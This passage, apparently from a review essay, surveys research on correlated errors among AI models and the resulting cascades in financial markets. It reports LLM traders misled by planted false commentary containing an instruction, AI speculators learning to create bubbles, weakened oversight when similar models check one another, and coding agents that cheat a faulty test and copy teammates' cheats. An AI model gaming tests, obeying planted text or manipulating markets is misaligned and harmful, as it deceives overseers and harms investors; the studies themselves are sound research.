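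A second formula in the same paper separates the effect of monoculture from that of shared information. It divides a model's error into a part common to all models of the same family, a part common to every model in the market, and a part unique to that model. Suppose these make up 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the variance. If everyone uses one family, the floor is 50 per cent of a single model's variance. If traders divide evenly among five families, the family errors partly cancel and the floor falls to 20 + 30/5 = 26 per cent. Adding more families cannot bring it below 20 per cent, because some errors, such as those caused by a false news story, are common to every model. The calculation assumes that the family errors are independent of one another, which may be too optimistic.

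### Do more capable models err more alike?

To estimate these correlations, Ross and colleagues gave each of the seven LLMs 64 invented market situations that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers to each situation and removed the part of the averages explained by the gap between price and value. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

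Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. The researchers measured capability with two measures unrelated to trading, a test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro and a rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The link was statistically significant for both (p < 0.001 for the test and p = 0.001 for the votes). Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

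The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model affects six data points. An ordinary significance test therefore overstates how certain the result is. The paper's table of capability scores lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the panel was seven of these, only three pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect of sharing one. Most of the models are also small and inexpensive, so the trend may not hold for larger models.

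The correlation may reflect more than shared mistakes, because the researchers removed each model's response to the gap but not its response to the price trend, the volatility or the analysts. If better models react more consistently to relevant information, their remainders will be more alike even when none has made a mistake. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, which tends to raise the measured correlation but should not change the floor, because random variation in separate answers does not add to what the models have in common.

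Larger studies outside finance support the main finding but not the one about providers. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Part of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which could mislead people too. In the study, models that shared an architecture or provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Choosing different providers may therefore help somewhat, but less among the best models.

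In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity allows for the agreement expected when two models are both usually right. The finding matters to any bank that uses one model to check another's work, because the second model is likely to miss some of the errors it would have made itself.

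Nobody has yet established why AI models err together. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models trained on overlapping data may learn to notice the same features. They also suggest that companies could be pushing their models towards the same responses by training them to give answers people prefer. Under either explanation, competition would not solve the problem, because each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model. Banks face a similar incentive in Haldane and May's argument about identical holdings.

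### A simulated market with false commentary

Correlated behaviour is harmful only if the models are wrong together. To see how correlated behaviour affects prices, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 at round 33 and dropped to 90 at round 66. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one LLM, which saw the price and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The price then moved by the net volume of buying, divided by the number of traders and multiplied by a fixed price impact.

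The researchers ran this market separately with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, five times for each condition. With all three, the price stayed closer to the true value as LLMs replaced more of the random traders. When every trader was an LLM, the average pricing error was between 1.3 and 2.1. It was smallest for the Gemini model, which bought or sold the most for a given gap between price and value. The traders' similarity helped here, because they agreed on a roughly correct value and all pushed the price towards it.

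In another experiment, every LLM trader also read the same eight market comments in each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, the LLMs still priced the asset better than random traders did. In a second version, the traders read in all eight comments that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should use a lower figure. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only LLMs rose to five to seven times that of a market of only random traders.

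When the asset's value jumps from 100 to 120, a trader that trusts the estimate sees an asset worth about 120 at a price near 100 and buys. A trader that believes the commentary lowers the estimate to between 92 and 96, concludes that the asset is too expensive and sells. Each additional LLM adds to the selling. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was misled the most, but three models are too few to show a trend.

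False information caused the damage in this experiment, and the researchers did not test whether a more varied group of models would have resisted it. All three models failed when tested separately, which suggests that mixing them would not have helped much. The commentary also included an instruction, so the result may partly reflect the models' tendency to follow instructions in their prompts. False news outside the experiment would usually contain no instruction, although someone trying to manipulate AI traders could add one.

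The test was also harsher than a real market because every participant except the random traders read the same false commentary, so nobody could see that the asset was cheap and profit by buying it. The researchers ran each condition of this experiment only three times. The simulation has one asset and a fixed price impact, so it leaves out fire sales that spread between assets and buyers who withdraw as prices fall. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such features of real markets could make the effects larger or smaller.

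### Evidence that LLMs herd less than people

Other experiments suggest that LLMs could make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), of the Federal Reserve System, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with LLMs in place of human investors in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The LLMs made more rational decisions than people did, relying mainly on their own private information and giving less weight to market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI investment advice might lead to fewer price bubbles caused by investors following the crowd.

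The LLMs still herded when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, in cases where herding was the best choice. Following others can be rational. Suppose each investor receives a private tip about whether an asset is good, each tip is right 70 per cent of the time, and the price is fixed. If two investors have each bought on a favourable tip, a third with an unfavourable one should buy too. The unfavourable tip cancels out one of the favourable tips, and the other leaves a 70 per cent chance that the asset is good. Later investors face the same choice, so the whole group can end up wrong if the first two tips were wrong.

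This exception could matter in practice, because investment firms are likely to tell their AI agents to make money. Hansen and Lee note that optimal herding improves market discipline but could still affect financial stability. They also found that the LLMs had picked up some human biases, so their behaviour was not based purely on calculation.

The type of AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour like a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw because others are doing so. The LLMs were less prone to runs and their behaviour varied, which is some evidence that LLMs will not always act alike. Their behaviour was also hard to predict,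 which makes it harder for regulators to prepare for.

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because an agent that ignores the crowd can still make the same mistake as everyone else. Investors in a herding experiment receive separate private tips, but if many funds get their information from the same news feed and interpret it with similar models, their "private" views will be correlated from the start. An agent that trusts its own analysis over the market price would be less likely to join a panic that other traders started, but more likely to persist in an error that the price could have corrected.

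## When correlated AI systems produce cascades

Correlated errors can make many AI systems sell at the same time, which pushes the price down. The total fall depends on how much more selling this first drop triggers.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, written κ, is the fraction of a price fall that returns as a further fall through the selling it triggers. If bad news lowers a price by 1 per cent and κ is 0.5, the selling that follows lowers it by another 0.5 per cent, the next round by 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total fall is the first one multiplied by

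1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + … = 1/(1 − κ)

A loop gain (κ) of 0.5 therefore doubles the initial fall, 0.8 multiplies it by 5 and 0.95 multiplies it by 20. At κ = 1, each round is as large as the one before, so the cascade continues unless new buyers or a trading halt stop it. The same increase in κ has a larger effect when κ is closer to 1. Raising κ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the total fall an eighth larger, while raising κ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall.

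An early case is portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fall to keep a fund above a chosen floor. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987, when the American stock market crashed. Suppose a fund worth $100 has a floor of $80 and keeps three times its cushion (the $20 above the floor) in shares, or $60. If shares fall 10 per cent, the fund loses $6 and its cushion shrinks to $14. The formula now allows only $42 of shares, but the fund still has $54, so it sells $12 worth.

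The loop gain, κ, is that 1.2 multiplied by the size of all such funds relative to the market and by the price impact. Suppose selling 1 per cent of the market lowers prices by 5 per cent. If the funds are worth 10 per cent of the market, κ is 0.1 × 1.2 × 5 = 0.6, and the final fall is 2.5 times the first. If they are worth about 17 per cent, κ reaches 1. These results depend heavily on the assumption that price impact is proportional to the amount sold.

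### A sudden jump into monoculture

Two models from 2026 disagree about whether AI adoption has a tipping point. Meng and Chen (2026) derive one in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. In their model, investment firms choose between AI and human judgement, and AI becomes more attractive as more firms use it. When many firms trade on the same prediction, their trading helps make it come true, so the prediction looks accurate. Managers who depart from the consensus and do badly also risk losing their jobs. Adoption can then have a low and a high stable level. As the pressure on managers' careers grows, the low level eventually disappears and adoption jumps to the high one.

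The model also has hysteresis. Analysts who rely on AI lose their own skill, so they do not return to using their own judgement when career pressure eases to its old level. Meng and Chen claim to prove that models like theirs cannot have hysteresis without some slow loss of this kind. That seems too strong, because a system with two stable states normally has hysteresis anyway, as in the simple equation that Guttal and colleagues used for markets. Decaying skill would make the return harder, but the model would probably have hysteresis without it.

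Meng and Chen then estimate how much monoculture enlarges losses. Their multiplier is 1/(1 − r), where r plays the part of loop gain:

r = φρβ/λ

Here φ is the share of firms using AI, ρ is the correlation between AI signals, β is how strongly a wrong price feeds back into an asset's real value (for instance, by making credit more expensive), and λ is price impact. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger.

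Meng and Chen had no direct record of which firms use AI, so they inferred AI use from the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their holdings. The average similarity between two managers' portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. The number of company filings that mention "artificial intelligence" rose from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021. Meng and Chen estimated φ at about 0.70 from the trend in holdings.

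This is weak evidence. The increase in similarity is statistically significant but small, and using it to measure AI adoption assumes much of what the model is meant to explain. Index funds and the growth of a few very large technology companies could also have made portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen control for both in further tests, but they call the resulting causal evidence suggestive. Their estimate of β, 0.28, comes from how slowly prices return to analysts' estimates of value, and they acknowledge that investors who learn slowly would produce the same pattern.

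One of their tests does distinguish the AI explanation from an older one. If crashes grow because indebted funds sell at different speeds, the spread in funds' returns should be wider in a crisis than in calm periods. If AI users share the same errors at all times, the spread in their returns should be about the same in both. Among firms that disclosed AI use, the spread in crises was 1.08 times its calm level, a ratio not significantly different from 1. Among other firms, it was 1.41 times the calm level. However, the data include few crises, and quarterly figures cannot show what happens within a day.

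The formula's use of λ is puzzling. Meng and Chen define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower λ should mean a deeper and safer market. Yet r rises when λ falls, and they describe that fall as a loss of depth. In the calculation for portfolio insurance, by contrast, a larger price impact makes the cascade worse. The estimate of 18 to 54 per cent depends on λ, because the three other figures multiply to only about 0.12, so an r of 0.15 to 0.35 requires a λ of roughly 0.8 to 0.3.

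In Meng and Chen's own simulation, the share of the 500 institutions using AI rose from 10 to 40 per cent over about 20 simulated years, so it did not reach a full monoculture either.

### A model without a tipping point

Kohli simulated AI advisers that manage portfolios of 20 large American stocks for clients. The advisers' opinions of the stocks are correlated, and the risk floor that Ross and colleagues measured sets the common part. Each adviser also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the advisers reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 per cent halve their holdings after a client has lost more than 15 per cent. The advisers also trade more after large price moves, because that is when clients open the app.

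Kohli measured how far the advisers' trading lowered the market in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The loss was 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when AI advisers managed 1 per cent of the market, 141 at 5 per cent and 216 at 15 per cent. A fifteenfold rise in adoption increased the loss only about three and a half times, and there was no critical share at which the loss surged suddenly.

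Price impact in this model grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as far. Each additional sale therefore moves the price less than the one before, and the loop gain shrinks as a cascade grows. When Kohli made price impact proportional to selling and gave every adviser a selling rule, the loss rose from 308 basis points at 5 per cent adoption to 1,052 at 20 per cent. The estimated loop gain was still only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6 per cent. This suggests that most of the loss came from advisers reacting to the same outside shock rather than to one another's sales, although the estimate is an average and the loop gain could have been much higher on the worst days.

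The absence of a tipping point thus follows largely from an assumption. Studies of large orders support the square-root rule, but it describes markets where buyers are still present. On 6 May 2010, buyers withdrew within minutes and price impact rose sharply. In Kohli's model, price impact rises with recent volatility, but the model has no separate intermediaries who can leave, and it caps the advisers' trading in each stock at one day's normal volume.

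The two models also conflict less than they seem to, because Meng and Chen's jump is in the number of firms that use AI, which Kohli fixes in advance. Adoption could therefore jump even if prices do not. Their results do conflict on whether sharing AI models increases losses. In Meng and Chen's formula, losses grow with the correlation between AI signals, but in Kohli's simulation, replacing fully independent opinions with a single provider hardly changed the market-wide loss, and if anything reduced it.

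The tipping point is far lower in a third simulation. The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) reports a conference session at which the investor Paul Kedrosky said that the market becomes synchronised and goes through a series of crises once AI makes up about 6 per cent of it, or even less. His AI traders watch the whole market and adapt to one another, while Kohli's follow fixed rules, which may explain the difference. Kedrosky called the work purely experimental and only outlined it, so it is a reason to test adaptive traders rather than evidence for a 6 per cent threshold.

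### Selling rules and remedies

In Kohli's simulation, shared opinions had little effect on the whole market because they mostly moved money between stocks. An adviser that favors one stock sells others to buy it, so millions of advisers that agree crowd into the same stocks without selling the market as a whole. A rule that reduces all holdings when volatility rises does make advisers sell across the whole market, and every adviser that follows it sees the same volatility. Reacting faster also increased losses. Among advisers with identical opinions, those that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused 1.5 to 1.9 times the loss of those that reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

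Shared models matter more when one of them fails. Kohli gave some advisers falsely pessimistic forecasts for five days. When only one provider's forecasts were false, the market fell by up to 105 basis points if that provider served 80 per cent of advisers, 67 if it served 40 per cent and 19 if it served 10 per cent. When every provider's forecasts were false, the market fell by 120 to 130 basis points, however the advisers were divided among providers.

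Kohli then compared remedies in pairs of simulations that were otherwise identical, with AI advisers managing 5 per cent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the market-wide loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | about 0% |
| Large random variation added to each adviser's opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A daily limit on AI trading once it becomes unusually heavy | −35% |
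| Different thresholds and settings in each adviser's selling rule | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Varied settings work because advisers no longer sell on the same day in response to the same rise in volatility. Spreading out trades did less against these volatility rules but worked better against rules that halve a client's holdings after a loss, since those cause large, sudden sales. The daily limit is a kind of circuit breaker that applies only to AI advisers. It took effect on 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 per cent when combined with the other two measures. Clients were not measurably worse off, and the combined reduction stayed between 59 and 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

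Kohli also replayed real market declines with advisers managing 10 per cent of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points, or by 252 with the combined remedy. They made the 2008 low slightly less severe, because they had sold early and bought back before the market reached bottom. The danger in this model is therefore greatest in fast crashes.

The main limitation is that Kohli's advisers are simple programs rather than LLMs, so they cannot change their behaviour in response to a remedy. Real firms might choose similar settings again if those settings performed best. Remedies can also backfire. In Meng and Chen's simulation, slowing down trading made extreme losses worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders did not replace them. Limiting institutions' reliance on AI worked best in that simulation, reducing volatility by 26 per cent. Brunnermeier's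 *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) calls circuit breakers "partly an illusion" when people cannot understand how AI agents decide, and proposes segmented markets that preserve a human fallback.

### Runs on a sound fund

AI investors can also start a cascade without fixed selling rules. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put agents that learn or reason into a simulated mutual fund, where each agent decides whether to withdraw its money early. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell hard-to-sell assets, which hurts the investors who stay and gives them more reason to leave. Theory predicts that everyone leaves a very weak fund and everyone stays in a very strong one. For funds in between, either outcome is stable, depending on what investors expect one another to do.

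The Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, ran even on sound funds once there was some risk that the fund's investment would fail. The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.3 with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. Staying is better on average, at 1.17. But if an agent has learned that average and gives its latest experience a fifth of the weight, a single failure lowers its estimate to 0.94, so it prefers to leave. Because it then rarely stays, it gets little evidence to correct its estimate. A run occurs when all the agents learn to leave in this way.

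The LLMs reasoned about the average payoff instead of learning from repeated losses, so the risk of failure hardly affected their choices, and they never left a strong fund. In the middle range, identical LLMs with the same instructions made different choices. Anand and colleagues read the LLMs' written reasoning and found that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Theory allows two outcomes in this range and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either, so small random differences in reasoning determined what each LLM chose.

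That disagreement may not last outside the laboratory, where investors usually have only partial information. When each LLM received its own slightly inaccurate report on the fund's health, the LLMs began to act alike. An investor with a bad report can infer that others probably have bad reports too, so they can all settle on leaving the fund whenever their own reports fall below a certain level. A monoculture of LLMs might therefore be more coordinated than tests with identical prompts indicate, although the shared rule would be tied to the fund's actual condition.

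AI agents can also learn to profit from instability. In simulations by Goldstein (2026), Winston Dou and a colleague, AI speculators learned to create bubbles by trading in tandem and then sold together, which caused crash-like falls in prices.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Cascades among AI agents can also occur outside markets. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents that write software. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, four fifths of them running the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written only to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their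 teammates' work.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, where it still showed other agents how to pass the test, 34 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated.

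Agents also cheated without copying others. In one experiment, 33 per cent did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Identical models were given the same sentence and many responded in the same way, which is the kind of shared error that monoculture produces, and herding then spread the cheating further.

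Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because whatever made one agent likely to cheat may have affected its neighbours too.

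The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, never cheated in any test and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow this kind of cascade, although it did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. Vaid's networks all used a single model, so they do not test whether mixing helps.

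### What other uses of AI lack

Vaid's agents had no shared price to react to. When an asset's price falls in a market, every holder takes the loss at once, including those who know nothing about the sellers, and a fund with a strict loss limit has to sell whether or not it agrees with them. A software agent has to read another agent's work before copying it, and can still refuse to copy it. If hospitals use the same diagnostic model, a flaw in it could harm many patients at the same time, but one hospital's mistake would not cause another's. The loop gain is then close to zero, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error.

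Prices also help to end a crash, because they make the fall visible and buyers can profit from assets that have become too cheap. Nobody earns a similar profit by finding a fault that agents have copied through a company's software, so the fault may last longer. An exchange can also halt trading for everyone within seconds and later cancel the most extreme trades. Agents working in many companies' systems do not act through a single exchange that could halt them all, and some of their actions, such as leaking a document, cannot be undone.

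Warnings were the closest equivalent to a trading halt in Vaid's experiments. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.
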